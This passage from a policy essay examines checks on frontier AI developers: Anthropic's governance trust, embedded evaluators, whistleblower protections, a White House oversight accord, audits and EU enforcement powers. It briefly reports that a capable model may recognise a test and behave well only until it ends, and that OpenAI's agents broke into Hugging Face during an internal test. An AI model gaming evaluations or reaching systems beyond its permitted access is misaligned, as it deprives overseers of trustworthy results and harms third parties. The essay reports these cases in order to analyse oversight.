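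Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as letting the founders overrule the trust after the share sale if the employees vote with them. Previously, the danger was that outside investors might overrule it to make more money. The founders and employees are the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. Employees might side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than about loyalty to Amodei, but the trust was supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on that.

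Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors on the committee that nominates board members. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects a majority of its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

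Embedded evaluators, like the METR researchers now working inside Anthropic, can find real problems. METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October, but OpenAI decided on its own to resume training.

The developer also decides which evaluators to admit, what they may see and whether they can come back next year. An evaluator who embarrasses the company risks losing access, but one who says nothing may make the company look more careful than it is. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the length of the placement and guaranteeing the right to publish, with exceptions for trade secrets and security flaws.

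Even evaluators with complete access would face a problem that Häggström raises about testing in general. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Worse, a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends, so evaluators can trust the results only if they already trust the model. Evaluators may therefore be more useful for watching the company, since they don't need the model to be honest to see whether managers ignored a warning or cut a test short.

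One advantage of whistleblowers is that management does not choose them. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for telling state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report.

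That protection would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, because he did not manage incidents and spoke to the public rather than the authorities. It also could not have restored the shares he gave up. Wider protection would cover more people like him, but also some who were mistaken or had a grudge, so the official receiving their reports would need the skill to tell them apart.

### The accord and the laws

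The White House accord of 29 September fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Developers monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

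CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, by which date they also "aim to" have the board committee meet. Most of the accord was therefore still a plan in mid-December.

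Each layer of oversight reports to the next, and the last reports to the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the directors. An independent director can still object or resign, but the accord, which Donald Trump called "morally binding", gives nobody outside the company the power to make it fix a problem.

The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so it has a stake in the answer, but the worry is real. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it at factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers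 assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so nobody should expect the same figure from AI audits. But the White House could copy the method cheaply by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them at random and paying them from a fund that all six companies contribute to.

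Existing law may give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely claims to be keeping the accord. The commission is already investigating several AI developers and can demand documents and testimony. But its power to act against deception works best when claims are precise, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

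Illinois has made outside audits a legal requirement. This fixes the accord's most obvious weakness, which is that a developer can change its mind about being audited. But the requirement doesn't guarantee that the auditor is independent or the standard demanding. A developer may also be able to publish an unfavorable audit and carry on, since an audit is a report rather than a permit. And Congress could override the state's law, which some AI companies would welcome if the federal replacement were weaker.

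The European Commission has the strongest powers of the six. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3 per cent of that is about $1 billion. Anthropic could easily pay that after its record share sale, but paying would not exempt it from an order to withdraw a model.

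These powers are weakest over internal testing, where some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The Commission must also compete for specialists with developers, who can pay far more, and it could hesitate to use its powers on American companies if the US government threatened to retaliate with tariffs.

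### The case for leaving it to the companies

Jensen Huang would let AI developers decide what to release. According to 24 Chasa, he calls the choice between rapid innovation and safety a false one. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose money if outsiders slowed them down, but his argument still deserves an answer.

The best argument for letting developers decide for themselves is that they know their own models better than any inspector does. Outsiders may block a safe model out of ignorance and deprive people of its benefits. A company that decides for itself also can't blame an official for the result.

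A regulator can defer too much to a company's expertise, as the US aviation authority did with the Boeing 737 Max. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the authority's officials did. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The authority had lacked the expertise to check what Boeing told it, and some of Boeing's employees had felt pressure from their managers. Outsiders who lack expertise come to depend on the company they are checking, so their independence provides little protection.

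Officials also have their own motives. Trump set up his Super Intelligence Force to keep America leading the world in the technology, and it is also supposed to report on the risks by about the start of February. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974, after critics complained that promotion had weakened regulation. European officials might be tempted to go easy on a European developer, and any government might use its access to a model to help its own spies.

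These are strong arguments against giving officials sole control of releases, but weaker ones against giving someone a second veto. Huang wants a leader to be able to stop a release. If an independent body could stop it too, the leader could still pause whenever he wanted, and the public would have some protection when he chose not to. The body would sometimes block a model it should have allowed. Those mistakes would probably outweigh the benefit of a second veto for a better writing assistant, but probably not for a model that its own developer thinks could help someone make a pathogen.

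### Who has to be trusted then

Someone who relies on an auditor instead of a chief executive still has to trust the auditor, and anyone added to watch the auditor has to be trusted too. In that sense, checks move trust to other people rather than replace it.

Outside checks can still reduce how much trust anyone needs. Suppose a well-meaning leader wrongly approves a dangerous model one time in ten. An auditor who catches four out of five of these mistakes cuts the failures to 2 per cent. A second check that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons cuts them to 0.4 per cent. The public then needs to believe only that the three will seldom fail together, not that any of them is exceptionally virtuous or capable.

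If the auditor just takes the leader's word, the failure rate goes back up to 10 per cent, as if there were no second check. If both checks depend on the same test results, and the company's staff have left out the worst ones, neither will detect the omission. This is the main weakness of the checks that existed in December 2026. Anthropic's trustees, the evaluators and the accord's auditors all get most of their information from the developer, which also chooses most of them.

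O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust is easier to achieve with checks like these than with leaders. Few people can judge whether Amodei or Altman is sincere, but many more can find out who chose an auditor, who pays them, whether they could publish a bad result, and what the company had to do in response.
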